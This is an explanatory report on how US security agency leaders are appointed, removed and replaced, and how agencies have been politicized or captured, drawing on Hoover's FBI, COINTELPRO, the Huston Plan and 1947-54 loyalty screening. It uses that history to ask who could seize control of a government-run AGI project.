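# Politicization and loyalty purges in the leadership of US security agencies, and what they imply for a government-run AGI project

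## Who leads the US security agencies and who can remove them

The US president picks the people who lead the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the intelligence agencies and the military. The Senate votes on most of those picks, but the president can later remove nearly all of these leaders without giving a reason. If a security agency ran the world's most powerful AI, these ordinary constitutional powers would raise the question of who could take control of that AI by changing the agency's leaders.

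Private companies build the leading AI systems today, but security officials already run some of the government's work on AI. In October 2026 President Donald Trump gave Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), a second job as White House AI czar. Clayton heads a new "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). In November he took on a third job, running the White House cyber office until the Senate acted on a permanent nominee, according to DiMolfetta's *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (2026). These jobs do not put him in command of a frontier AI model. A government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence would go much further. AGI means AI that matches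 people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them.

### The agencies and their lines of authority

The FBI investigates federal crimes and hunts spies and terrorists inside the United States. It is part of the Justice Department, and its director has answered to the attorney general since the 1920s, according to a 2011 U.S. Senate report.

The DNI coordinates the intelligence agencies from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), a separate office that Congress created in 2004. Under the U.S. Code's section *Director of National Intelligence*, the DNI is the president's principal intelligence adviser and works subject to the president's "authority, direction, and control". The same section keeps the DNI outside the Executive Office of the President, the group of White House staff offices. Clayton's two extra jobs are both White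 House jobs, so the separation that Congress wrote into the law is now rather weak in practice.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathers foreign intelligence, largely from human sources, and carries out covert operations. Its director formally reports to the DNI. But according to an article on the DNI's office in the legal forum Just Security, CIA directors kept their operational authority and often had closer access to presidents, while the DNI's influence depended mostly on whether the president trusted the person in the job.

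Two more intelligence agencies are part of the Defense Department and answer to the secretary of defense. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. General Joshua Rudd heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. In September 2026 he began reorganizing the NSA into five "mission centers", including one for AI (Matishak, 2026, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*). The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) studies foreign armed forces for the Pentagon and commanders in the field.

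The Joint Chiefs of Staff are the most senior officers of the armed services. They advise the president and the secretary of defense, with their chairman as the principal military adviser, but they do not command forces. Orders go from the president to the secretary and then to the combatant commanders, who control forces in the field.

All of these chains of command end at the president, who therefore starts with legal authority over both the DIA and the FBI. Someone who took control of the DIA alone would gain little power over the FBI.

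### How leaders come and go

Senate confirmation is the main check on who is appointed. Senators can examine a nominee closely or vote largely along party lines. The Senate confirmed Clayton as DNI, for example, by 51 to 47 on party lines (ABC News, *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence*, 2026). The Senate has no equivalent vote on removals.

Fixed terms mostly do not protect the heads of security agencies from removal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs has a four-year term but, under the U.S. Code's section on the chairman, serves "at the pleasure of the President". The FBI director has a ten-year term, but the Congressional Research Service's *FBI Director Nominations, 1973-2017* (2018) notes that no statutory conditions limit the president's power to remove him. Insulating officials, meaning making them hard to remove or direct, would take something like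 for-cause removal, under which a president may dismiss an official only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct.

Congress deliberately left the FBI director without for-cause removal protection. Lawfare's *Why Did Congress Set a Ten Year Term for the FBI Director* (2024) recounts the debate. Senator Robert Byrd suggested making the bureau an independent agency, which would have meant for-cause limits, but Congress did not take up the idea. In the hearings, Professor Milton Lowenthal argued that law enforcement involves choices of policy and value, and that those choices should, within limits, be "subject to the control of the democratic process". The courts determine how far Congress could protect such officials.

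The law limits the president's power to dismiss military officers from the service, a protection that civilian agency heads lack, but he can still relieve them of a post. Brookings' *Does the president have the power to fire or punish military officers?* (2025) explains that no one doubts this power, which Abraham Lincoln used repeatedly in the Civil War. Under the U.S. Code's section *Commissioned officers*, dismissal from the service requires the sentence of a general court-martial, the commutation of such a sentence, or, "in time of war", an order of the president. Under 10 USC 804, an officer whom the president dismisses by order can swear that the dismissal was wrongful and demand a trial, which the president must then convene. US law has no agreed definition of when the country is at war, so Brookings expects that a fight over a peacetime dismissal could reach the Supreme Court.

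General Stanley McChrystal's case shows the difference between removing an officer from a post and removing him from the military. When he lost command of the forces in Afghanistan in 2010, he remained a four-star general on active duty for a while. Slate's *Fire at Will* (2010) pointed out that if he had declined to retire, President Barack Obama could have recommended a court-martial or a separation board but could not have dictated the result. Few generals refuse to retire. Three- and four-star ranks go with particular posts, so an officer who loses the post and stays in the military falls back to a lower permanent grade, with a large cut in pay and pension.

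This protection does little to prevent capture. The officer keeps his commission and perhaps his income, but the command, which is what a faction would want, passes to someone else the same day.

Congress could in principle do more. In *Congress's Power over Military Offices*, the legal scholar Zachary Price argues against the common view that the president has complete control over who does what in the military. He argues that Congress may assign a particular power, such as the authority to launch a nuclear weapon or a cyber operation, to a particular office that it creates by statute. It seems Congress could assign control of a military AI system in the same way. But Price also treats removal by the president as the constitutional default, and giving one officer sole authority is a weak safeguard if the president can replace that officer.

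Below the leadership, staff at the security agencies have less protection from firing than staff elsewhere in the government. Most career civil servants can appeal a firing to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent tribunal. Federal personnel law excludes the CIA's staff from that appeal, along with most staff of the FBI and of the Defense Department's intelligence agencies, where the main exception is military veterans with hiring preference. The usual justification is that an open hearing could expose secret work. A new agency head who wants to fire many career staff therefore faces fewer legal obstacles at the CIA than at, say, the Department of Agriculture.

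### Acting officials

A president who does not want to wait for the Senate can name an acting official, who temporarily fills a Senate-confirmed post without being confirmed to it. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 governs most such appointments. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2025) lists three classes of people who qualify. The first assistant to the vacant post takes over by default, but the president may instead choose a senior official of the same agency or anyone the Senate has confirmed to any executive branch post.

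The last class makes the law so loose. On June 2, 2026, Trump announced that William Pulte, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, would become acting DNI. Pulte had no national security experience, but his Senate confirmation to regulate housing finance legally qualified him. Berry (2026), in *Pulte's Appointment Shows Flaws in the Vacancies Act*, counts more than 350 officials who currently hold Senate-confirmed posts and could fill any vacancy on the same basis. A nominee for DNI, whom the Senate vets, must have "extensive national security expertise", but Berry concludes that this requirement probably does not bind an acting DNI, whom nobody vets for the job.

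The president's power to use the Vacancies Act for this post is disputed. The law that created the DNI is newer than the Vacancies Act, and under it the principal deputy "shall" act as DNI when the post is vacant. Some scholars read this as the only lawful route. The Justice Department (2019) advised that the president could pick someone else when the DNI and his deputy both resigned that summer. Berry would close the gap by requiring acting officials to come from the same agency or, for a small office like ODNI, from a related one.

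An acting official may also serve only for 210 days from the vacancy or, once the president has sent a nomination, for as long as that nomination is "pending in the Senate". The Senate confirmed Clayton on July 28, 2026, but the administration did not swear him in until the following week, and Pulte stayed on in the meantime. The Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank where Berry works, argued that Pulte's authority had ended with the vote and that anyone he fired afterwards would have a strong case in court. That reading is persuasive, and the Justice Department read the text the same way in 1999. But a lawsuit comes after the fact, and in an agency that ran a powerful AI, a week might be long enough for an acting head to change who may give the system instructions.

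### Four routes to capture

*Politicization* is the use of an agency's powers, findings or jobs to serve the interests of a leader or party instead of the agency's legal mission. A *loyalty purge* is the removal of several officials for perceived disloyalty to a leader or faction, regardless of their performance. *Capture* is the end state, in which one person or faction can direct the agency's powers for their own ends and others can no longer stop them. An agency can undergo a good deal of politicization, and even a purge, without being captured, as long as courts, Congress or its own staff can still block an order.

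The obvious route is to **replace the leader** with someone loyal. This is quick and, under the rules above, mostly lawful, but a new director still needs thousands of people to carry out what he wants.

A leader may try to frighten the staff. In September 2025 Trump told a gathering of generals and admirals that he would fire military leaders who opposed him, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officers who disagreed with his agenda to resign (Firstpost, *Does Donald Trump really have the power to fire military leaders?*, 2025). Earlier that year, after Hegseth had moved to replace the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, Military.com published a report headlined *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025). A purge of six people can lead far more officers to keep quiet to save their careers, but this effect is hard to measure because counts of firings don't include them.

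A president can also **bypass the institution** without removing its leaders. Under George W. Bush, civilian officials knew that the senior military lawyers opposed the administration's policy on torture. They kept those lawyers out of the small "war council" that produced the legal memos permitting it, according to a former Navy lawyer in Just Security's *How the Pentagon Personnel Firings Threaten Our Apolitical Military*. A bypass requires no vacancy or Senate vote, and outsiders may not learn of it for years. Congress responded in 2008 by raising the services' top lawyers from two stars to three, which makes them harder to ignore but no harder to remove.

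The last route starts inside the agency, with **a head who serves himself**. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI for 48 years, until his death in 1972. The attorney general, not the president, had chosen him, and the Senate never voted on him. Elected leaders could not or would not remove him. More insulation would have made this problem worse, because any rule that shields a good director from a bad president also shields a bad director.

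### Telling lawful control from a loyalty purge

So the power to remove these leaders can't simply be abolished. Voters choose a president partly to change what the agencies do, and a general or spy chief who could not be fired would answer to nobody they had elected. Harry Truman's removal of General Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War is the standard example of the power used well. MacArthur was very popular and openly disagreed with Truman's strategy. Truman was heavily criticized for relieving him, but Congress backed Truman after an inquiry. Even a critic of the 2025 firings can accept the principle. Charles Dunlap, a retired general and former deputy head of the Air Force's lawyers, wrote that if an administration's policies are lawful, it has the right "to have leaders who will carry them out". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal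 Advice?* quotes him.

A president who wants personal obedience signs the same order that Truman signed, so the legality of a removal does little to tell the cases apart. Five other criteria help, and the later sections apply them to each episode.

**Stated reasons.** Truman fired MacArthur for a specific reason, his public defiance over the conduct of a war. In February 2025 Trump fired the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Charles Q. Brown, and Hegseth sought replacements for other top officers, including the services' senior lawyers. The former Navy lawyer in Just Security found no misconduct, insubordination or specific failure that explained these decisions. Hegseth said the lawyers were not "well suited" and that he wanted the best available, but he also said he did not want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks". The second remark weakens his case more than the first supports it, because federal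 law forbids anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with these lawyers' independent advice. However, officials can easily offer a reason for a dismissal, and a vague one proves little by itself.

A documented performance failure suggests that a removal was ordinary management. The absence of one is weaker evidence of a purge, because a president may fairly remove a competent officer who will not carry out a lawful policy. It also matters whether the person was removed at all. *Kash Patel's FBI loses another top official* (Walker, 2026) describes the September 2026 departure of Andrew Bailey, co-deputy director of the FBI, as part of steady turnover at the top of the bureau. Such turnover can come from a purge, a badly run office or people finding better jobs.

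A recommendation to remove an officer carries more weight when it comes from a superior who knows the officer's work, or from an inspector general (an internal watchdog who reports to the agency's head and to Congress), than a tip from a political activist does. Truman consulted his senior civilian advisers and the Joint Chiefs before he removed General MacArthur.

The choice of successor can help show whether a removal was a purge. MacArthur's successor, Matthew Ridgway, was a career general who was already commanding the army in Korea. Pulte came to ODNI from housing finance, and critics immediately suspected that Trump had picked him for loyalty. Choosing an unqualified successor takes away the most natural innocent explanation for a removal, that the president wanted the job done better, though choosing a qualified one does not rule out a purge.

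**What conduct followed.** The new leader's conduct is probably the most telling of the five, since it shows what the leader was appointed to do, but it can still be ambiguous. The Washington Examiner's *Bill Pulte takes over as DNI with no FISA off-ramp in sight* (2026) reports that Pulte began on June 19, 2026 with instructions to shrink ODNI and send staff back to their home agencies. A president may reasonably want a smaller ODNI, but cutting it is also a way to get rid of people. Investigations of the president's rivals, or intelligence findings rewritten to suit him, would be much clearer signs. But such evidence arrives months or years after the removal, when the new leader has already held the agency's powers.

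## Hoover's FBI, 1924 to 1972

J. Edgar Hoover began as a reformer. In the early 1920s agents of the Bureau of Investigation, which became the FBI in 1935, had spied on senators who were looking into corruption in President Warren Harding's administration. Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone took over the Justice Department in 1924, fired the bureau's director and put Hoover, then 29, in charge. Stone wanted agents to investigate crimes and leave people's opinions alone. He warned that a secret police could become "a menace to free government" because people are slow to notice its abuses. Fifty years later the Senate's Church Committee investigated what the intelligence agencies had done at home. Its *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) quotes Stone's warning and concludes that events had confirmed it.

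Hoover did much of what Stone asked. He dismissed patronage hires, recruited agents with training in law or accounting, centralized the country's fingerprint records and opened a crime laboratory in 1932. Beverly Gage's biography *G-Man* (2022) presents him as a sincere believer in expert, nonpartisan government service who built a very capable agency but abused it because of his views on race and communism. The credit seems deserved, and the Church Committee noted that Hoover even opposed the wartime incarceration of 120,000 Japanese Americans. But good training and orderly files made the bureau better at whatever its director wanted done, including political work.

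### How he stayed for 48 years

Eight presidents, from Calvin Coolidge to Richard Nixon, kept Hoover on. His power began with control over his staff. FBI agents had no civil service protection, so he could promote, transfer or fire them as he pleased, and even senior officials avoided contradicting him.

William Sullivan, who ran the bureau's domestic intelligence work from 1961, contradicted Hoover in October 1970 by telling an audience in Williamsburg, Virginia, that race riots and student unrest came from problems in American society and the war in Vietnam, and that the Communist Party had nothing to do with them. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) recounts that Hoover asked how he was supposed to get his appropriations if Sullivan kept downgrading the party. A year later, Hoover locked Sullivan out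 of his office for good.

Hoover looked after the members of Congress who set his budget. After the Republicans won the 1952 elections, the FBI decided to help the House Un-American Activities Committee and similar panels as much as possible in their hunt for communists. Hoover ordered 24 field offices to report on "subversive persons" at 56 universities and colleges. A month later he warned the appropriations subcommittees about communists in education, according to *Hoover and the Un-Americans*.

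Hoover also had public support. From the 1930s on, films, radio shows and friendly reporters portrayed his agents as heroes. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a staff report on the bureau's covert operations against Americans, includes testimony from an FBI supervisor that people he met socially in the 1950s told him they felt safe from communism because the bureau was handling it.

Presidents got favors. Every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's allowed or encouraged agencies to supply political intelligence, the Church Committee found:

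- Roosevelt asked the FBI to put on file the names of people who had sent the White House telegrams against his defense policy.
- Harry Truman received inside information on labor unions' negotiating plans and on what journalists were about to publish.
- Dwight Eisenhower received reports on Eleanor Roosevelt's purely social and political contacts with foreign officials.
- John F. Kennedy's administration had the bureau tap the phones of a congressional staff member, a lobbyist and a Washington law firm.
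- Lyndon Johnson wanted checks on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in 1964. He also asked the FBI to compare senators' statements on Vietnam with the Communist Party line.

Nixon's requests became part of the case for impeaching him. In 1974, the House Judiciary Committee accused him of misusing the FBI and of ordering officials to conceal records of its wiretaps (Prados and Nichter, *Spying on Americans*, 2020).

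These favors are a clear case of politicization. They also protected Hoover, because a president who had asked for such material had good reason not to make an enemy of the man who supplied it.

The law required Hoover to retire when he turned 70, in January 1965. On May 8, 1964, President Johnson exempted him "for an indefinite period of time" (*Executive Order 11154*, 1964). Johnson announced the waiver in the White House Rose Garden and thanked Hoover on the nation's behalf (*Remarks Honoring J. Edgar Hoover on His 40th Anniversary as Director*, 1964). The Democratic Speaker of the House and the Republican leader in the Senate attended.

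The waiver kept Hoover in office but made him more vulnerable, since Johnson or a successor could withdraw it. The Church Committee staff thought this made him more careful. They described the waiver as subject to annual renewal, though Johnson's order contains no such provision.

So a president could have removed Hoover at any time, and quite easily after 1965. Nixon considered it in 1971 but gave up. In October he told aides that Hoover might pull the temple down with him, Nixon included. Sullivan, who had watched Nixon give way to Hoover in 1970, attributed Nixon's deference partly to friendship and partly to a political debt, since Nixon owed Hoover some of his reputation as an anti-communist. Sullivan also mentioned Hoover's files.

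### Gathering, filing and using information

The bureau's rules required less outside approval for more intrusive surveillance. According to the Church Committee, agents needed the attorney general's approval for each ordinary wiretap but relied on blanket permission for hidden microphones, which they often had to break in to plant. They frequently sought no approval from outside the FBI to open mail or commit burglaries, known in the bureau as "black bag jobs". Between 1940 and 1966 they opened and photographed at least 130,000 first-class letters in eight cities. The mail openings violated federal law, and the committee found that the break-ins apparently violated state laws against trespass and burglary. Paid informants, who also needed no warrant, reported on meetings they attended.

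Most of this material went into ordinary files. FBI headquarters built up more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, 65,000 of them opened in 1972. A typical file covered more than one person or group, and clerks could look up any of the names in a general index.

The FBI kept the most sensitive papers out of that index. Memos requesting permission for a burglary carried the words "Do Not File". A senior official kept the headquarters copy in his own office, and the field office destroyed its copy after the next internal inspection. An employee who searched the central records for a court could then honestly report that he had found nothing.

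Hoover kept another set of files, marked "Official and Confidential", in his own suite. In 1975, the Church Committee asked the bureau about them, and Attorney General Edward Levi told Congress that they included damaging material on presidents and members of Congress. Their full extent will probably remain unknown. After Hoover died, his secretary, Helen Gandy, destroyed other papers, which she described as personal correspondence.

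Hoover's files could give him influence even if he never released them, because a politician who suspected that Hoover had a file on him had reason to stay friendly. There is little proof that Hoover openly blackmailed anyone, and he would seldom have needed to. The bureau also gave material to reporters, employers and other agencies. Its file on the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, for example, later helped to end his government career. At one point the FBI also had a list of at least 26,000 people to detain in a national emergency.

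### COINTELPRO and the campaign against King

In 1956 the FBI went beyond surveillance and began COINTELPRO (short for "counterintelligence program"), a series of secret operations to disrupt American political groups and "neutralize" their members. It did so partly out of frustration with Supreme Court rulings that limited what the government could do openly against dissident groups. FBI officials used methods they had developed against Soviet agents.

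The Communist Party was the first target (1956 to 1971). The bureau added the Socialist Workers Party (1961 to 1969), "white hate" groups (1964 to 1971), "Black nationalist" groups (1967 to 1971) and the student-based New Left (1968 to 1971).

The Church Committee counted 2,370 operations that the bureau approved. Some were trivial, such as mailing *Reader's Digest* articles to college administrators. In others, agents wrote anonymous letters accusing people of cheating on their spouses, tried to get people fired, or had the tax authorities audit a professor to distract him from politics. In the most dangerous operations, agents encouraged violence between rival groups or falsely labeled a member of a violent group as a police informer. The bureau's reports listed at least four assaults as "results". The head of its racial intelligence section testified that, as far as he knew, nobody had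 died because of a false informer label. When asked whether that was luck or planning, he said it "just happened that way".

FBI officials defended the programs as a way to prevent violence by keeping people out of dangerous groups. The committee agreed that preventing violence is a proper aim, and some of the targets were violent. But agents also targeted two students who had defended the use of a four-letter word at a free speech demonstration, and it is hard to see what violence this could have prevented. The students had shown "obvious disregard for decency", which is not a federal crime. The bureau conceded in its own paperwork that the New Left did not seem to have inspired the demonstration.

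The FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King Jr. started as a security investigation. In 1962 the bureau began investigating his organization, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, because it suspected that King was taking advice from two communists, according to a report by the House committee on assassinations in the National Archives' *JFK Assassination Records*. One of the two, Stanley Levison, denied that he had ever belonged to the Communist Party. The New York Review of Books pointed out that the bureau never substantiated its charges against King, and that his organization barred communists and their sympathizers from its staff.

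An investigation like this could hardly end. When a field office concluded that a prominent adviser to King was not a communist sympathizer, headquarters told it to keep investigating. Headquarters wrote that there might be no evidence that the man was a communist, but that there was not "any substantial evidence that he is anti-Communist" either.

In 1963, Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved an FBI wiretap on King. Kennedy was the only outside official whose permission the FBI needed, and he benefited from the political information the tap brought him. Agents also planted microphones in King's hotel rooms and recorded his private life.

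In 1964, shortly before King was to receive the Nobel Peace Prize, the FBI sent him a tape of such material and threatened to make it public unless he killed himself, according to a reference article from the publisher EBSCO. The accompanying anonymous letter did not use the word suicide, but King and his aides understood it as urging him to kill himself. The bureau later included his nonviolent organization in its program against Black nationalist "hate groups". The Church Committee concluded that the attempt to destroy King violated the law and "fundamental human decency".

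The bureau's leaders chose King as a target and decided which methods to use against him without needing a president's order, so the King case was politicization by the agency's own head.

### The Huston Plan

By the mid-1960s Hoover was growing cautious. In July 1966 he banned burglaries, and he cut back on bugs and wiretaps. Intelligence officials later gave the Church Committee several explanations, none of which involved a change in his view of the law. They said that Senate hearings had turned the public against wiretapping, Johnson had stopped backing him, and better security made burglars easier to catch. Some thought he was simply an old man protecting his reputation.

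Nixon and his aides wanted more surveillance because they believed that foreign governments were behind the antiwar movement, and they were annoyed when the agencies found little evidence of this. Tom Charles Huston, a White House lawyer in his late twenties, became an ally of Sullivan, who blamed Hoover's restrictions for how little they had found. In early 1970 Hoover strengthened their case by breaking off formal contact with the CIA because its director, Richard Helms, had refused to tell him which FBI man had given information to a CIA officer in Denver.

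On June 5, 1970, Nixon called in Hoover, Helms and the heads of the NSA and DIA and told them to report on how to get better intelligence on domestic radicals. Hoover chaired the committee, and Sullivan ran the drafting sessions at CIA headquarters. Nobody consulted the attorney general or the agencies' lawyers. Huston later testified that he could not recall anyone in the working group objecting that some of the options were illegal.

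Hoover refused to sign the draft until Sullivan persuaded him to add his objections as footnotes. The footnotes infuriated the heads of the NSA and the DIA. At the signing on June 25, Hoover went through the 43 pages one at a time, asking for comments and calling Huston "Mr. Hoffman" and "Mr. Hutchinson". All four directors signed. Huston then recommended mostly the strongest options to Nixon.

| Method | What Huston recommended | Hoover's footnote |
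|---|---|---|
| International communications | Let the NSA monitor Americans' messages on international lines | None |
| Wiretaps and bugs | Use more of them on people judged a major internal threat, and on foreigners | FBI coverage is adequate; other agencies may seek the attorney general's approval and do it themselves |
| Mail | Open the letters of selected targets | Opposed: "clearly illegal" and likely to leak |
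| Burglary | Allow it for foreign secrets and against urgent domestic targets | Opposed |
| Campus informants | Expand coverage of student groups | Opposed: would endanger investigations and bring complaints about academic freedom |
| Military undercover agents | Keep the existing limits | Opposed to using them |
| Permanent joint committee | Create one to evaluate domestic intelligence | Opposed, but would accept periodic joint estimates |

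Huston told the president plainly that burglary was illegal, and called it "the most fruitful tool". On July 14 H. R. Haldeman, the White House chief of staff, wrote back that Nixon had approved the plan. Nixon signed nothing, and the order went out under Huston's name on July 23. The head of the DIA and his assistant joked that the White House had passed it down about as low as it could go.

Hoover walked to the office of Attorney General John Mitchell, who had never heard of the plan. Mitchell was angry that the White House had bypassed him and agreed with Hoover. On July 27 he told Nixon that the risk of disclosure was greater than the likely benefit. Nixon withdrew his approval, and by the end of the next day the agencies had photocopied their copies and returned them. Huston complained to Haldeman that Hoover would look more powerful than the president.

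Hoover had defended the law on paper, but Sullivan remembered him giving a different explanation in private. Hoover told him that he had approved burglaries and mail openings for years and did not object to continuing them, but that it was getting dangerous and "we are apt to get caught". He would continue only if someone above him took responsibility.

Sullivan is a weak witness on this point. Hoover had forced him out by the time he testified, and during the drafting Sullivan had pretended to Hoover that he opposed the changes he was promoting. But Hoover's letter to Mitchell supports him. Hoover restated his objections in it, then offered to carry out the plan at Mitchell's direction, provided that the bureau could seek specific authorization for the sensitive techniques in each case. He wanted signed approval, which Nixon had been careful not to give.

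Hoover's footnotes still mattered because, as Prados and Nichter argue, they meant that Nixon would be approving the plan over the objections of his own FBI, a risk that Hoover may not have meant to create. Nixon would probably have gotten his plan if the director had been compliant. Later presidents could conclude from this that a director who owes them his job is safer for them than one who does not.

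Withdrawing the plan changed little. The CIA kept opening mail, as it had since 1953, even though it had let the report to Nixon include the false claim that such work had stopped. The NSA kept adding Americans to its watch list until 1973. The FBI lowered the minimum age of its campus informants from 21 to 18 and opened about 10,500 new cases on Black student groups and members of Students for a Democratic Society, a leading New Left organization. The White House also got a permanent committee in December 1970, but it did little beyond writing poor reports. Mitchell had read a document that described mail opening as illegal and implied that it had happened, but he did not investigate. He testified that he "did not focus on it".

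### The missing outside check

Hoover's independence blocked one president's illegal plan, but it also protected Hoover's own illegal operations for much longer. Independence from the White House is therefore no safeguard if nobody else can see what the agency is doing, and in Hoover's time nobody else really tried to look.

Attorneys general were formally Hoover's superiors. One told the Church Committee he had been too busy to keep track of the bureau's work, and another said it would have been politically impossible for him to stop it. The FBI could show that it had given various attorneys general, presidential advisers and members of a House appropriations subcommittee at least a hint of its operations against communists and white hate groups, but it had left out the harmful techniques. There is no record that any of these officials asked for more, and the bureau treated their silence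 as permission.

Congress had even less control. The executive branch had set up the FBI's intelligence work in 1936 on its own initiative, and the Church Committee found that its own inquiry into that work was the first substantial one by Congress. The courts seldom heard a case, partly because victims, such as a professor who faced a tax audit or a wife who opened an anonymous letter, did not know who had harmed them.

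COINTELPRO ended in 1971 because of a burglary. In March, a group of antiwar activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, stole its files and mailed copies to newspapers. With more exposure likely, Hoover shut the programs down the next month, but he kept his job.

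## Loyalty screening and the atomic program, 1947 to 1954

In March 1947 President Truman ordered a loyalty check on every civilian employee of the executive branch, about two million people, and on every applicant. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a new civilian agency, had taken over the atomic bomb program from the Army that January. In 1954 the AEC used its own version of the loyalty check to exclude J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the bomb, from the program. This episode is the closest the United States has come to a loyalty purge inside a government program for a decisive technology.

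### The loyalty program

The pressure for loyalty checks came mainly from Congress. *The Administrative Law of McCarthyism* (Handler 2026) traces it to the Republicans who won control in the 1946 elections and distrusted a civil service that Roosevelt and Truman had staffed. Some of them wanted to remove more than spies, including Senator Alexander Wiley, who warned of "men of leftist thinking" in public administration. Truman ordered the checks partly because a House committee had threatened to run them itself.

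The fear of spies had a real basis. *McCarthyism and the Second Red Scare* (Storrs, 2015) reports that records opened in the 1990s revealed more than 300 American Communists who had passed information to the Soviets, mostly during the Second World War. Some were technicians on the Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime atomic bomb program.

Under Truman's *Executive Order 9835* (1947), investigators checked names against FBI files and, for applicants, also against those of the House Un-American Activities Committee and the local police. A suspected employee received written charges and could bring a lawyer to a hearing before his agency's board. If he lost, he could appeal to the agency's head and then to a Loyalty Review Board, whose decisions were advisory. The possible grounds for charges ranged from espionage to "sympathetic association" with any group on the attorney general's list of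 subversive organizations. The list grew to roughly 280 groups, and Storrs notes that very few of them did anything illegal.

Accused employees often never learned who had accused them. The FBI could withhold an informant's name even from the employing agency if it gave the agency enough information to evaluate the informant and stated in writing that secrecy was essential.

In its early years the Loyalty Review Board was fairer than these rules required. Its chairman, Seth Richardson, at first assumed that employees had to prove their loyalty beyond a reasonable doubt. After a colleague explained what the drafters had intended, the board decided that the evidence of disloyalty had to outweigh the evidence against it. It told agencies that membership in a listed group proved nothing by itself. When the attorney general sent FBI files to one agency to get it to reopen closed cases, Richardson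 told him "in words of one syllable" to stop.

Members of Congress complained that the board cleared too many people, and two presidents responded by tightening the rules. Truman's *Executive Order 10241* (1951) lowered the standard of proof for dismissal. Eisenhower's *Executive Order 10450* (1953) replaced the loyalty test with a broader security test and closed the review board to new cases.

| Order | Ground for removal | Who decided |
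|---|---|---|
| Truman, 1947 | "reasonable grounds exist for belief" that the person is disloyal | Agency head, with the review board's advice |
| Truman, 1951 | "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person" | Agency head, with the review board's advice |
| Eisenhower, 1953 | Employment is not "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security" | Agency head |

After the 1951 change, doubt counted against the employee. According to Storrs, agencies had cleared more than 9,300 people after full investigations under the first standard, and they reopened at least 2,756 of those cases under the second. Eisenhower then ordered another review of old cases.

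Formal dismissals were rare. Storrs estimates 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations among more than five million people screened between 1947 and 1956. For Truman's program alone, the journalist Clay Risen, in an article on Portside, counts 560 firings, 6,828 people who resigned or withdrew their applications, and no spies discovered. Handler finds that agency boards ruled for the employee in 77 percent of 13,086 cases. These counts cover different years and groups, but in the first two, far more people left than were fired. In 51 cases over five years, employees left before the State Department's loyalty board could decide, and in at least 20 of those cases the board had already voted to bring charges and hold a hearing. Some of those people may have been guilty, and others may just have wanted to avoid the ordeal.

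Gay employees had less chance of defending themselves, because the government treated homosexuality itself as a security risk. A 1950 law let the heads of eleven sensitive agencies, including the AEC, dismiss people on security grounds. The government then purged gay employees at the State Department and elsewhere. Eisenhower's order listed "sexual perversion" among the matters to investigate, and over the next two decades the government investigated and fired many thousands of gay, lesbian and bisexual employees, according to OutHistory's *President Eisenhower issues Executive Order 10450*. Officials argued that foreign agents could blackmail them. The main example in a 1950 Senate report was an Austrian officer from before the First World War. The policy also made blackmail easier, because exposure now meant losing one's job.

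The Supreme Court later cut the program back. In *Cole v. Young* (1956), it limited summary dismissal on security grounds to jobs that affected national security. In 1957 it ruled for the diplomat John Service because the State Department had broken its own procedures in firing him. The department's own board had repeatedly cleared Service before the Loyalty Review Board overruled it. Handler argues that the purge ultimately strengthened the civil service, because the hearings and rules of evidence it produced spread to ordinary firings. That seems right for employees like the food inspector who brought the *Cole* case. But almost every important job in a secret weapons program is sensitive, so *Cole* offered little protection there.

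### The design of the Atomic Energy Commission

The Army wanted to keep a large role in atomic energy after the war. It helped draft the May-Johnson bill of 1945, which Congress and eventually Truman rejected because it gave the military too much power over the technology's future. The Manhattan Project's scientists had pressed that argument hard, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb.

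Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill put civilians in charge of the atomic program. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, objected to giving them custody of the weapons as well. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the debate as sometimes bitter and says McMahon's side saw continued military control as contrary to American traditions. Truman signed the bill on August 1, 1946. Congress conceded in the opening section of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society.

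The act created a commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A General Advisory Committee of outside experts advised the commission on technical questions. Congress set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber and sole jurisdiction over atomic bills. The commission had to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed".

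The act gave the commission a lot of insulation and oversight for one agency. But it also required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people who would see atomic secrets, and it let the commission decide whether to give them access. The scientists who advised the commission had no comparable protection.

### The case against Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee from 1947 to 1952. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the committee unanimously advised against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. Its members doubted that the existing design would work, and most of them objected on moral grounds to a weapon with no limit on its destructive power. The commission split three to two against the crash program. Lewis Strauss, a financier and one of the two in favor, lobbied for it, and in January 1950 Truman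 decided to go ahead.

Strauss also had a personal grievance. At a congressional hearing in 1949 Oppenheimer had ridiculed his objections to exporting radioactive isotopes for research. Eisenhower made Strauss chairman of the AEC in July 1953. By then Oppenheimer had left the advisory committee and was only a consultant, with a contract that ran until June 30, 1954.

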